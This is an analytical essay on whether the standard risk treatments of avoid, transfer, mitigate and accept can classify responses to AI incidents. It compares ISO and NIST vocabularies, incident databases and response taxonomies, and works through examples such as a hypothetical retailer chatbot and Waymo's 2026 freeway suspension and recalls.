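# Avoid, transfer, mitigate, accept: can the four standard risk treatments classify responses to AI incidents?

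## The four risk treatments and what an incident report records

Risk treatment is the step in risk management where an organisation decides what to do about a risk it has identified. Textbooks and company policies usually list four options: avoid the risk by staying out of the activity that creates it, transfer some or all of the cost to somebody else, mitigate the risk by making harm less likely or less severe, or accept it. People who collect reports of AI incidents, events in which an AI system harmed someone or came close to it, also have to classify responses, such as withdrawing a system, patching it or paying a claimant. Most risk managers already know the four categories, but two common responses fit them poorly. A company may deny that anything went wrong, and a court or regulator may intervene. The categories also rest on the assumptions that whoever chooses the treatment bears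 the remaining risk and that somebody can check whether the treatment was carried out, both of which are less secure for AI incidents.

### Risk, its owner and its bearer

ISO 31000 is the general risk management standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The current edition, *Risk management* (2018), defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", where an effect is any deviation from the expected, good or bad. The standard covers risk "faced by organizations" of every size and sector, so the objectives are the organisation's own.

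A hypothetical retailer's chatbot handles 50,000 conversations a year and, in one of every thousand, gives a customer wrong information that costs them £200. The expected harm is £10,000 a year, spread across 50 customers. The retailer's risk, in ISO's sense, is the effect of those errors on its own objectives, through refunds it may have to pay and customers it may lose. If hardly anyone complains, that effect could be close to zero even though customers still lose the £10,000.

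Harm to outsiders can still enter the calculation. ISO's full vocabulary is in a companion standard, ISO 31073, which replaced ISO Guide 73 in 2022. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reproduces ISO 31073 without change. The vocabulary allows many kinds of objectives, including health, safety and environmental goals. A retailer chooses its own objectives, and if it chose fair dealing as one of them, it would have to count its customers' losses as well.

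The same vocabulary supplies most of the other terms needed:

- A **risk owner** is the "person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage risk". At the retailer this might be the head of customer service.
- A **control** is any measure that maintains or modifies risk, such as a filter on the chatbot's answers. ISO adds the caution that controls do not always have the effect people intended or assumed.
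- **Residual risk** is the risk that remains after treatment, and it can include risk that nobody has identified.

"Risk bearer", meaning whoever suffers if the harm occurs, has no entry. The nearest term is "interested party", which is much wider and covers anyone who can affect a decision or be affected by it, including regulators and shareholders as well as victims. The drafters evidently knew that outsiders can be left with some of the risk, because they define risk tolerance as the readiness of an organisation *or an interested party* to bear the residual risk.

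With AI systems, the risk's owner may also be hard to identify, because the developer who builds the system and the deployer who uses it may each own part of the risk. The retailer's customers deal only with the deployer and may never learn who the developer was.

### Seven options, and how they become four

ISO 31000 has seven risk treatment options, though many summaries credit it with the four classes. The seven appeared in ISO Guide 73 and in ISO's *Risk management* (2009), the standard's first edition, and the 2022 vocabulary repeats them. An organisation can stop an activity or decide not to start it, take more risk to pursue an opportunity, remove the source of the risk, change the likelihood, change the consequences, share the risk with others, or retain it by informed decision. Engineers Australia's *Risk treatment*, a reference page for practising engineers, gives the same seven.

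The mistake is easy to make because neighbouring standards do list four. e-Governance Academy's *Risk Treatment and Security Controls* gives the options in ISO/IEC 27005:2018, on information security, as modification, retention, avoidance and sharing. A 2007 ISO text on incident preparedness listed avoiding, optimizing, transferring and retaining, according to *Risk Treatment* in BCMpedia, a glossary for business continuity staff. National definitions are looser. Fraunhofer's *Risk Treatment* compiles official definitions from many countries, including a Philippine list of four options, one of which is "risk treatment", and a British definition with only two outcomes, controlling the risk or tolerating it.

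The University of Waterloo's *Risk Responses* gives project managers four strategies for threats, with an example of each: avoid (cancel the project), transfer (buy insurance), mitigate (choose a different supplier), and accept (put money aside in case the risk occurs).

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses more than one list of risk responses. Its publication on information security risk, SP 800-39, has five, which the glossary entry NIST's *risk response* gives as accepting, avoiding, mitigating, sharing and transferring. The entry covers risk to individuals, other organisations and the nation as well as to the organisation's own operations and assets, a broader scope than ISO's. NIST also has a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, whose central part is NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023). Under item MANAGE 1.3, organisations should plan responses to their high-priority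 AI risks. The options "can include mitigating, transferring, avoiding, or accepting", which leaves the list open to other responses.

The table below matches the lists by the wording of their definitions. The third row is a matter of judgement, because removing the source of a risk only sometimes means ending the activity.

| ISO's seven options | The four classes, as in NIST's MANAGE 1.3 | Project management | NIST SP 800-39 | What the four classes lose |
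|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not starting the activity, or stopping it | Avoid | Avoid | Avoid | Whether the activity ended or never began |
| Taking or increasing risk for an opportunity | None; nearest is accept | None for threats; "exploit" and "enhance" for opportunities | None | Risk taken on purpose, for gain |
| Removing the risk source | Mitigate, if the activity goes on | Avoid or mitigate | Mitigate | Whether the cause has gone |
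| Changing the likelihood | Mitigate | Mitigate | Mitigate | That harm should happen less often |
| Changing the consequences | Mitigate | Mitigate | Mitigate | That each event should do less harm |
| Sharing the risk | Transfer | Transfer | Share or transfer | That the first party usually keeps a part |
| Retaining it by informed decision | Accept | Accept | Accept | Nothing, provided the decision was informed |
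| No equivalent | None | Escalate (a later addition) | None | Passing the decision to a higher authority |

Some of these losses would hardly trouble a project manager. For AI incidents two of them are more serious.

The first is risk taken for gain. Suppose a developer loosens a model's safety filters after an incident because users found them annoying. It has deliberately raised the risk to win or keep customers. ISO has an option for this, but among the four classes the response can only go under "accept", along with the response of a company that looked at the same risk and changed nothing.

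The second problem is that "mitigate" merges source, likelihood and consequence. Our retailer could delete the outdated returns policy that the chatbot has been using, add a check that blocks most wrong answers about refunds, or bar the chatbot from handling orders above £50. Deleting the policy removes a source of error, the check makes harm less likely, and the £50 limit reduces the loss from each error without making errors less frequent. OnlinePMCourses (2023), a training site for project managers, says the profession's main handbook "conflates" reducing impact and reducing likelihood. The same problem affects incident data, because each measure needs different evidence. A falling count of errors shows that the check works, but not whether the £50 limit does.

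The word "mitigate" is also ambiguous. ISO notes that people sometimes use "risk mitigation" for any treatment that deals with negative consequences, so a company that announces it has "mitigated" an issue may have patched the system, switched it off or bought insurance.

Organisations can also combine the options. The Art of Service's *risk treatment option*, a commercial digest of standards, reports that ISO 31000:2018 allows this and that ISO/IEC 23894, the guidance on AI risk, adopts the same rule. If a company suspends a chatbot for a week, brings it back with a filter and renegotiates its contract with the developer, a record that allows only one class would have to omit two of these responses.

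### From insurance to project management

The four classes are older than any of these lists. The term "risk management" appears in management writing from the 1920s and in the titles of books and articles from the 1950s, and most of the early research dealt with finance and insurance. The classes suit a firm deciding what insurance to buy. It will pay an insurer to cover some losses, and it has to prevent, avoid, or pay for the rest itself. In that setting, the firm choosing the treatment is usually also the firm that stands to lose the money, so there was little need for a separate word for the risk bearer.

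Project managers adopted the list later, in stages. Their professional body, the Project Management Institute (PMI), publishes a handbook called the PMBOK Guide. In *The ascent of risk*, Goodman (2005) traced how successive editions dealt with risk. The first, in 1987, covered risk identification, analysis and response. The 1996 edition had three responses: acceptance, mitigation and avoidance. The 2000 edition added transfer. The 2004 edition listed avoid, mitigate, transfer and accept as the responses to threats, with a matching set for opportunities. Goodman attributes the 2004 changes partly to mainstream risk management, such as insurance and corporate governance.

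The list had four strategies when Usmani (2015) summarised it for PMI candidates in *Risk Response Strategies for Negative Risks or Threats*. The sixth edition, in 2017, added "escalate", for threats beyond the project manager's authority. Open Exam Prep's *Threat Response Strategies*, an exam guide from June 2026, still lists "exactly five strategies". It is less clear whether the eighth edition, published in 2025, keeps escalation. PMExams' *PMBOK 8 Core Risk Processes and Response Logic in Plain Language* lists the responses to a threat as avoid or reduce, transfer or share, and accept, without escalation. Both guides are third-party study aids, and PMExams' is a loose paraphrase, so this is not enough to conclude that PMI has dropped the fifth strategy.

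A deployer often cannot repair a model that it rents from a developer, but it can escalate the fault to the developer and wait. None of the four treatments describes this response well, because the risk has not changed yet and the deployer has not necessarily chosen to accept it.

### Two revisions under way

Both ISO 31000 and the NIST framework are being rewritten, and neither revision had produced a final text by the summer of 2026.

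The status of ISO's *Risk management* (2018) changed to "to be revised" on 11 October 2024, and a committee draft of the third edition followed. The Serbian standards institute's catalogue lists 7 January 2026 as the start of the ballot on that draft, and a later version of the entry lists 1 March as the close of comments. The British standards body BSI, which runs the committee's secretariat, lists a drafting stage from 7 April on its page for *RM/1*, its national committee on risk. In June, ISO's project page still listed the draft at the stage where comments had closed. According to ISO's August bulletin (ISO, 2026), a draft international standard needs approval from at least 75 per cent of the member bodies that vote, and a final draft then needs the same approval. The 2018 edition remains current until then.

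The committee's page at ISO lists an ad hoc group on societal risk management, alongside a working group on legal risk and a formal liaison with the ISO/IEC committee on artificial intelligence. The ad hoc group might lead to a future ISO text that looks beyond risk "faced by organizations" to risk carried by others, but it cannot change the scope of a standard by itself.

NIST's revision stems instead from the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025, which directed the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to the notice above NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). In August 2026 the notice still described the revision as in progress. Those instructions would affect passages such as the one calling for diverse teams in risk decisions, but not the four responses in MANAGE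 1.3. NIST may change more than the plan required.

### Before the event and after it

An AI incident report describes an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. It typically identifies the system, its developer and deployer, the people harmed and the kind of harm. Three public collections are the best known. The AI Incident Database opened in 2020 and is now run by a non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative. It takes submissions from the public, and its editors group the press reports on each event under one number. AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is an independent repository that Charlie Pownall started in 2019. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an automated monitor that finds incidents and hazards in news coverage from around the world.

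All three rely heavily on journalism, so most of what they can record about an incident's aftermath is what a company told a reporter or what came out in court. It therefore makes sense to define a response broadly, as anything an actor is reported to have said or done because of the incident, whether or not it changes any risk. Apologies, lawsuits, software updates and flat denials all count.

"Response" already has a narrower meaning in risk management, where NIST and project managers say "risk response" for what ISO calls "risk treatment". One of the definitions in NIST's glossary requires an "intentional and informed decision" about an identified risk. A statement that a press office improvises on the day a story breaks may not reflect such a decision, but it still belongs in the incident report.

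Treatments and responses differ more fundamentally in timing. A risk owner chooses a treatment for events that may happen, based on an estimate of how likely and how bad they are, whereas a response follows an event that has already happened to identifiable people. Before any complaint, the retailer expects 50 errors a year at £200 each, a total of £10,000. Withdrawing the chatbot reduces that to zero, at least for errors by the chatbot, and a filter that halves the error rate reduces it to £5,000. Insurance or a contract with the developer would change only who pays. Accepting the risk would change neither the expected loss nor who pays, though the retailer would preferably keep some money in reserve.

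Suppose one customer has lost £200 and gone to the newspapers. No treatment can make that loss less likely, because it has already happened. A refund and the filter are both responses to this incident, but only the filter treats the risk of another. The refund repays the customer without preventing next year's errors, while the filter protects about 25 future customers but doesn't return this one's £200.

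When a response to an incident changes the likelihood or consequences of a recurrence, it is also a treatment of that future risk, so the four classes can apply to it. Much of what companies do after an incident is of this kind. Incident reports also inform the estimates on which later treatments depend. NIST's framework includes public incident reports among the evidence for judging how likely and how large an AI system's impacts may be.

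The line is harder to draw when an organisation has planned its response in advance. The 2004 PMBOK Guide recognised a "contingent response", a plan carried out only if some trigger occurs. Goodman applied the whole scheme to a trek in the Everest region, where the risk was severe altitude sickness. Under avoidance, the plan listed a preventive drug, a limit of 300 metres' ascent a day and "Don't go". Only the last is avoidance by ISO's definition, since the others make illness less likely while the trek goes on. The plan listed bottled oxygen, medication and evacuation by helicopter under acceptance. The trek's project manager then climbed an extra 250 metres to watch a sunset and fell ill with fluid on the lungs, and the team brought him down from 5,500 to 4,200 metres in less than a day. Anyone coding that from a newspaper would call it mitigation, because the descent and the oxygen limited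 the harm. In the plan it was acceptance, because the team had gone ahead knowing the danger and prepared for the worst. The same actions therefore fall into different classes depending on whether one codes what the team decided beforehand or what it did afterwards.

The 2009 edition of ISO 31000 explicitly linked the vocabulary of risk to that of incidents. It noted that an "event" could also be called an "incident" or "accident", and that an event without consequences could be called a "near miss" or "incident". The 2018 edition omits both notes. NIST's AI framework links risk treatment to incidents most closely, describing treatment as comprising plans to respond to incidents, recover from them and communicate about them. On that reading, a planned press statement could be part of a treatment.

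## How responses to AI incidents are sorted now

No published scheme for AI incidents appears to offer avoid, transfer, mitigate and accept as the options for recording a response. Most schemes hardly deal with responses at all. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main taxonomies and finds that some classify why an incident happened and others classify the harm it caused. It also compares the reporting frameworks of the European Commission, the OECD and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It discusses the timeline, the system involved, the cause and the impact as common elements, but not what anyone did in response.

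The field for an incident's "end date" in the Commission's template is ambiguous. Sidhu and colleagues point out that it could mean the day somebody fixed the system or the day the harm stopped.

A few groups have nevertheless classified responses, some using guidance on what companies ought to do and others using news reports of what happened. The two kinds of source produce very different lists.

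### The OECD's "action taken" field

In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025), Perset, Aranda and Rispal designed a reporting format that any country could adopt. They collected 88 candidate fields from four existing resources, including the AI Incident Database and the OECD's portal for product recalls. They kept 29, of which ten appeared in at least three of the resources and 19 filled gaps. Seven of the 29 are mandatory, including the severity of the incident and the type of harm.

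Field 27, "If applicable, action(s) taken", is optional. Whoever files the report can tick prevention, mitigation, ceasing, remediation or "other", in any combination, and explain each choice in free text.

The framework does not define these words. "Ceasing" presumably means stopping the system or the activity, and "remediation" means repairing harm that has already occurred. The line between prevention and mitigation is less clear. The retailer's filter from the previous section, which halves the chatbot's error rate, could count as either. A denial, a lawsuit, or a decision to transfer or accept a risk would have to go under "other".

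Field 27 also has no set place to record who took the action. Perset and colleagues describe it as a place for people from the developer or deployer to explain what they did, although regulators, users and victims can file reports too. Elsewhere in the format, "compensation" is one option for quantifying harm, and failure to comply with the law is one possible link between an AI system and an incident. If the retailer paid its customer £200, the payment might therefore be recorded as a measure of how bad the incident was.

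### A tag for official responses

The AI Incident Database began collecting responses earlier and defined them much more narrowly. *Introducing AI Incident Responses* (Schwartz, 2022) announced a form through which organisations could report on incidents involving their own systems. The form followed the practice in computer security, where companies share what they learn from attacks so that others can protect themselves. The plan was to encourage companies to take part by praising them on the database's website.

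According to the AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident Response”*, an AI incident response is a "public official response" from an entity "allegedly responsible for developing or deploying" the system. Such a response typically explains what happened and why, and what the organisation has done or will do to repair the harm and prevent another incident.

One of the database's two examples comes from Knightscope, a maker of security robots. In July 2016 one of its robots collided with a 16-month-old boy at a shopping centre in Palo Alto, California. The company published a report in which it apologised and said its robots had travelled more than 25,000 miles without a reported incident. The editors accepted the report as a response but noted that it contained little about prevention.

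The other example fits the definition only loosely. Facebook removed a network of fake accounts that used AI-generated faces. It had neither made nor used the faces, but its statement was counted as a response in the AI Incident Database because a platform has a responsibility to protect its users.

Even when read this broadly, the definition leaves out responses by regulators, courts, police, legislators and victims, as well as anything a company does without announcing it. A missing tag also doesn't show that a company stayed silent, because the company may have ignored the incident or nobody may have looked for a statement.

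Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined how editors had used the response tag. The copy of the database they downloaded in March 2025 held 962 incidents and 4,743 news reports. Editors had tagged 163 reports as responses, covering 48 incidents (5 per cent). The researchers read the tagged reports and found that only five met the database's own definition of a response. No company appeared to have submitted its response directly.

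Some of the other reports contained a company's reply to a journalist or regulator, and these replies often shifted the blame. *Sports Illustrated*, for example, faced accusations of publishing articles under the names of authors invented by AI. A spokesperson for its publisher said the articles came from an outside supplier, which had given assurances that humans wrote them.

Other reports described people who had no responsibility for the system. After AI-generated nude images of pupils circulated at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, the editors tagged 21 reports about parents, the school, the police and legislators. The database lists neither a developer nor a deployer for this incident, so under the strict definition it could not have had a response.

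For anyone designing a response field, the most useful result is probably that the editors did not always follow their own rule. People reading about the aftermath of incidents kept finding events that seemed like responses, and most of those events did not fit a category reserved for official company statements.

Controversial incidents are also more likely to have tagged responses. Incidents with no known developer or deployer make up 9.4 per cent of the database but 29 per cent of the incidents with tagged responses. Those where one organisation was both developer and deployer make up 45 per cent of the database and 33 per cent of the incidents with tagged responses. Richards and colleagues warn against reading such figures as rates for AI incidents in general, since nearly all the reports are in English and a handful of people submitted many of them.

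### Measures recommended in guidance

Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, approached the subject from the other end. Working mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), they read 13 documents from 2023 to 2025 that recommend ways to reduce AI risks. The documents included NIST's guidance on generative AI, the International AI Safety Report and a Californian bill. The team extracted 831 measures and sorted them into four categories with 23 subcategories:

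| Category | Measures | Examples of subcategories |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and oversight | 248 | Risk management; protection of whistleblowers |
| Technical and security | 101 | Model alignment; content safety controls |
| Operational process | 295 | Testing and auditing; incident response and recovery |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | Risk disclosure; user rights and recourse |
| Not classified | 16 | None |

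The researchers had tried sorting the measures by stage of risk management and by who carries them out. They settled on sorting partly by the stage in an AI system's life and partly by whether a measure acts on the technology or on people, because this mixture fit the most measures.

Few of the measures deal with what happens after an incident. The subcategory for incident response and recovery has 30 measures, under 4 per cent of the total, and the one for user rights and recourse has 19. Denial and lawsuits have no subcategory.

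Saeri and colleagues define a mitigation as "an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk", and they extracted only items that met this definition. A company that denies a fault does not make the fault any rarer or less harmful, so its denial does not count as a mitigation. A decision to accept a risk would also be excluded.

The other reason is the choice of sources. Guidance describes what an organisation should do, so it would not include denying a real fault or being sued. The 13 documents deal mainly with organisations that develop or deploy the most capable general-purpose models, and the researchers acknowledge that they give less attention to regulators, purchasers, users and affected communities. Law enters the taxonomy only as a source of good practice, through ten measures from the Californian bill.

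### From guidance to news

Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Works?*, tested the MIT taxonomy against 9,705 news articles from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor. They extended it in three steps where it fell short.

First, they gave each article to GPT-5-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, with instructions to extract the mitigation actions that the article explicitly mentioned. The model found at least one in 6,893 articles, or 71 per cent (the paper also gives the number as 6,902). One of them was a *Daily Mail* article about disturbing videos on YouTube's app for children. The model extracted nine items:

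- YouTube apologised for the videos.
- It removed more than 50 channels.
- It had stopped running advertisements on more than 3.5 million videos since June.
- It enforced its guidelines more strictly.
- It put age limits on content that targeted families inappropriately.
- It took inappropriate content off the app.
- It stated that it acts quickly whenever it discovers such content.
- It said that thousands of people would be working around the clock to flag content.
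- It began using machine learning to identify the most harmful content.

All nine count as mitigation actions in the data, but the apology would probably have failed the MIT team's test, the remark about acting quickly is a general claim, and the round-the-clock work is a promise. The extraction lists the other six as done, without separating what YouTube told the newspaper from what the newspaper checked for its article, "YouTube Kids app is STILL showing disturbing videos".

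In the second step, the same model drafted categories from the extracted actions, producing a separate draft for each batch of 2,000 incidents. One draft category for the AI Incident Database was "Service and feature shutdowns or rollbacks", with subcategories such as removing apps from stores.

The third step was manual. The researchers compared the drafts with the MIT taxonomy and set aside whatever did not match. From this remainder they added two subcategories to existing MIT categories, one for investigating incidents and one for training and support. The rest became four new categories with seven subcategories between them:

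- Corrective and Restrictive Actions: withdrawing or disabling a system or feature, or limiting where and how people may use it.
- Legal, Regulatory and Enforcement Actions: lawsuits, prosecutions and court orders in one subcategory, and regulators' investigations, fines and new rules in the other.
- Financial, Economic and Market Controls: compensation, taxes and sanctions, together with restrictions on market access such as delisting a product or voluntarily halting sales.
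- Avoidance and Denial: formally rejecting responsibility, intent or the existence of harm. This includes refusing to remove content or shut down a system, and insisting that the company has complied with the law.

"Avoidance" in the category Avoidance and Denial means almost the opposite of "avoid" in risk management. There, a retailer avoids the risk of wrong answers from its chatbot by withdrawing it. In this dataset, that withdrawal falls under Corrective and Restrictive Actions, and a retailer that refuses to withdraw its chatbot falls under Avoidance and Denial. Merging the dataset with a conventional risk register by matching the words would put the two retailers in the same group.

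The new categories also overlap. The paper lists settlements as an example of both court intervention and compensation. A company's decision to pause a product launch could fall under usage limits or market restrictions.

After completing the taxonomy, the researchers had GPT-5-mini label each article's actions with up to five of the 32 subcategories. This produced 23,994 labels, about 3.5 per article. With a limit of five, the labels could omit part of a long response like YouTube's, unless several of its actions share a subcategory.

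The paper's headline result is a "67% increase of the original subcategory coverage". The percentage compares labels, as the 9,629 given to new subcategories equal 67 per cent of the 14,365 given to old ones. It is easily mistaken for growth in the number of subcategories, which rose by 39 per cent, from 23 to 32. More clearly stated, 40 per cent of all labels went to subcategories that the MIT taxonomy lacked. On these figures, guidance documents leave out a large part of what newspapers report after an incident.

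The 40 per cent figure depends on the labelling, and there is little evidence that the labelling is accurate. The researchers reviewed 300 randomly chosen texts and revised their prompts until the results satisfied them. They counted a label as accurate if they agreed among themselves that it fitted. The paper doesn't give an accuracy rate or say how often the reviewers disagreed. The reviewers also judged labels that the model had already proposed, which makes it easier to accept a plausible label than if they had coded the texts from scratch. The share of labels in each category changed by only 1 to 3 per cent from one prompt to another, but a model can make the same mistake consistently.

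The extraction step may also introduce errors. The MIT team tried using language models to extract measures, but went back to doing it by hand because the models sometimes invented, combined or omitted measures. GPT-5-mini may do better on short news articles than those models did on long guidance documents, but Popchanovska and colleagues publish no error rate to show whether it does.

Finally, the dataset counts articles, and a well-known incident can appear in all three collections. The paper describes no step for merging duplicates, so one incident may contribute several sets of labels.

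### Counting repair

In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) focused on justice for the people harmed. They drew on theories of punishment, of repairing relationships and of changing the conditions that allow harm, and looked for "reparative actions" in 1,060 incidents from AIAAIC. Three researchers reviewed every incident summary and identified 671 incidents with a tangible outcome, such as a refund or a redesign. They built the categories from a random 200 of these, then checked 20 more and found no new kind of action.

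GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, then coded all 1,060 incidents for ten actions, which the researchers had grouped under four goals. An incident can have several actions. The last column of the table shows the model's accuracy against human coding on 20 test cases per action.

| Goal | Action | Incidents | Share of 1,060 | Most frequent actor (incidents) | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
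| Acknowledgment | Public outcry | 95 | 9.0% | General public (70) | 85% |
| Acknowledgment | Perpetrators' communication | 541 | 51.0% | AI companies (489) | 85% |
| Attribution | Investigation of harm | 357 | 33.7% | Regulators and government (220) | 80% |
| Attribution | Initiation of lawsuits | 176 | 16.6% | Affected users (84) | 95% |
| Remedy | Repercussions, such as fines | 114 | 10.8% | Regulators and government (101) | 95% |
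| Remedy | Compensation | 65 | 6.1% | AI companies (53) | 80% |
| Reform | AI design changes | 112 | 10.6% | AI companies (109) | 80% |
| Reform | Content removal or product recall | 121 | 11.4% | AI companies (97) | 90% |
| Reform | Discontinuation | 47 | 4.4% | AI companies (39) | 85% |
| Reform | Law or policy change | 79 | 7.5% | Regulators and government (54) | 95% |

AI companies responded to incidents with statements far more often than with any other action. They made a statement in 489 incidents and paid compensation in 53. Apologies, justifications and denials are all counted in one category, "perpetrators' communication". For example, when Tesla faced a lawsuit over a crash, it released vehicle logs to suggest that the driver was at fault. This counts as the same action as an airline's promise to correct its chatbot, so readers cannot tell from the table how often companies denied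 responsibility.

It classes fines, which usually go to a regulator, as repercussions, and money for the people harmed as compensation. But the compensation count mixes voluntary payments with compelled ones. It includes €3,800 that a Milan court ordered Google to pay an entrepreneur over its autocomplete suggestions, and relief that a background-check company provided without a court ruling.

The validation is more informative than Popchanovska and colleagues' because it includes numbers. Human coders agreed on 93 per cent of actions and 90 per cent of actors, though each pair compared only five cases. The model matched the human coding on 87 per cent of actions and 79 per cent of actors.

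These rates are good enough to show that statements are common and compensation is rare, but the exact counts for the rare actions are less certain. The model labelled about 995 incidents as having no compensation. If it wrongly labelled just 3 per cent of such incidents as having compensation, it would produce about 30 false cases, nearly half of the 65 in the table. It could also have missed real cases.

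The paper is also not entirely consistent in how it groups responses into goals. Its summary table puts content removal and product recall under reform, as above, but its text discusses them under remedy. The share of incidents with any reform is 28 per cent in one passage and 22 per cent in another. The ten separate counts are therefore safer to reuse than the four totals.

### The same response in different schemes

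Suppose a customer sues the retailer over its chatbot's wrong answer. The retailer denies responsibility, later settles for £200, and eventually switches the chatbot off for good. The table classifies each event by the schemes' published definitions and examples, with some judgement where these are vague.

| Event | OECD field 27 | AI Incident Database tag | Popchanovska and colleagues | Xiao and colleagues |
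|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer sues | Other | Not a response | Court and law enforcement interventions | Initiation of lawsuits |
| Retailer denies responsibility | Other | Only if it issues an official statement | Avoidance and Denial | Perpetrators' communication |
| Retailer settles | Remediation | Only if it issues an official statement | Court interventions or financial remedies | Compensation |
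| Retailer switches the chatbot off | Ceasing | Only if it issues an official statement | System and feature restrictions | Discontinuation |

Such differences explain why the studies seem to disagree about how often anyone responds to an AI incident. Seventy-one per cent of articles mention at least one action by anybody, an AI company made a statement in 46 per cent of incidents, and 5 per cent of incidents have a tagged response. The samples differ too, but much of the gap comes from what each study counted as a response.

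## Avoid and mitigate: withdrawing a system or changing it

The four classes work best for withdrawing an AI system or changing it. A response counts as "avoid" if the activity that produced the harm has stopped, and as "mitigate" if the activity continues but harm is now less likely or less severe.

News reports usually show whether a company has withdrawn a system, since customers and journalists notice when a service disappears. It is harder to tell whether a change has reduced errors. If a retailer adds a filter to its chatbot, outsiders can see that the chatbot is still running, but on the day of the announcement they can't tell whether it makes fewer errors. Someone who codes "mitigate" from a news report is therefore mostly coding what the company intended. This works if the record keeps that intention separate from any evidence that the fix worked.

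The label "avoid" is also easy to misread. In everyday English, a company can take steps "to avoid errors" while carrying on as before, which is mitigation. Popchanovska and colleagues use "avoidance" to mean evading responsibility, and they call it a risk-management strategy for limiting liability, so readers can't be sure which meaning applies even when a text mentions risk management.

The category of Corrective and Restrictive Actions doesn't map directly onto either avoidance or mitigation, because it mixes full withdrawals with limits on features and use. A researcher would have to go back to the articles to separate the two. A new response form could prevent the confusion by offering "stopped the activity" in place of "avoid".

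### Less likely or less harmful

NIST's *Manage*, the part of its online AI playbook about responding to risks, describes risk as a combination of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. A mitigation can reduce either one, depending on what counts as the event.

Suppose the retailer adds a notice telling customers to check the refund rules before they rely on the chatbot. If the event is a wrong answer, the notice reduces its consequences, because fewer customers act on it, but doesn't change its likelihood. The notice does reduce the likelihood if the event is a customer losing £200. Incident reports are about harm, so it makes sense to treat the harm as the event, as the table does.

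| Measure | Effect on the likelihood of harm | Effect on the severity of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on outputs | Fewer bad outputs reach anyone | None for those that get through |
| Human check | A reviewer can stop an error before the system acts | A reviewer who looks afterwards can limit or reverse the damage |
| Rollback | An earlier version lacks the newer faults, but may bring back old ones | Restoring deleted data reduces the loss from an error already made |
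| Warning to users | Fewer people rely on a wrong output, if they read the warning | Usually none |
| Cap on speed or spending | Small, though a slower car has more time to stop | Each failure does less damage |

The distinction affects which measure looks better. If the notice persuades 30 per cent of the retailer's 50 affected customers a year to check first, the other 35 lose £7,000 in total. With a £50 limit on the orders that the chatbot handles, as many as 50 customers could lose money, but no more than £2,500 in total. The notice may therefore lead to fewer complaints, even though customers lose more money overall than they would under the limit.

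### Waymo and the level of description

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Three Waymos had entered a construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, and another had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. The DMV called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety".

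Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It continued testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, and its driverless cars kept running on city streets, where the company says it provides more than half a million rides a week. Freeway driving had been available in only five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

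Whether Waymo avoided the risk or mitigated it depends on how one describes the activity:

| Activity | Has it stopped? | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless freeway driving in California | Yes, by order of the DMV | Avoid |
| Driverless freeway driving in the US | Yes, for the time being | Avoid |
| All freeway driving, including tests | No, but a specialist sits behind the wheel | Mitigate |
| Waymo's ride service as a whole | No, but it keeps off freeways | Mitigate |

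All four rows are accurate, so two coders could agree on every fact and still put the case in different classes. The same problem arises with any product that has separable parts, because removing one feature avoids that feature's risk and mitigates the risk of the product as a whole.

ISO's definition of avoidance refers to "the activity that gives rise to the risk" but does not specify how broadly to describe that activity. An incident report can base the description on the incident itself. Here, the danger came from driving on freeways without a human driver. That activity stopped, so the response is avoidance, and the record should also show that city rides continued.

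The description also must not be too narrow, or every repair will count as avoidance. If the activity were "driving into closed freeway lanes", a successful software patch would stop it too. One workable rule is to describe the activity without mentioning the failure. "Carrying passengers on freeways" passes because it is a service that Waymo can choose whether to offer, while "driving into closed lanes" is the failure itself. By the same rule, the retailer that deletes an outdated returns policy has mitigated the risk, since its chatbot still answers questions about returns.

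Headlines about the case used another misleading word, "recall". Waymo filed two recalls with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) on 19 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Each appears to cover the company's entire fleet of 4,488 cars (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026), but neither took the cars off city streets.

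The first recall dealt with closed freeway lanes. As an interim remedy, Waymo removed freeway driving while engineers worked on a permanent one. The second dealt with police officers directing traffic by hand, and followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer who was then briefly obstructed. Waymo had already completed the software update for that problem on 6 November. The first recall was therefore avoidance and the second was mitigation, but both would fit Xiao and colleagues' category of "content removal or product recall".

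### Pauses, partial bans and relaunches

A temporary pause counts as avoidance for as long as it lasts. Sataua reports that Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide in May 2026 and gradually resumed them from late July. Once the rides resumed, the remaining response was mitigation, consisting of any changes Waymo had made during the pause. An entry reading only "avoid" would have been out of date by August, so the entry for a pause needs a start date and, once the pause ends, an end date.

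Reports often omit the end date of a suspension. Popchanovska and colleagues mention that Air Canada "fully suspended" its chatbot after a case that cost it US$482 in refunds, plus legal costs. The word "suspended" doesn't make clear whether the chatbot would return.

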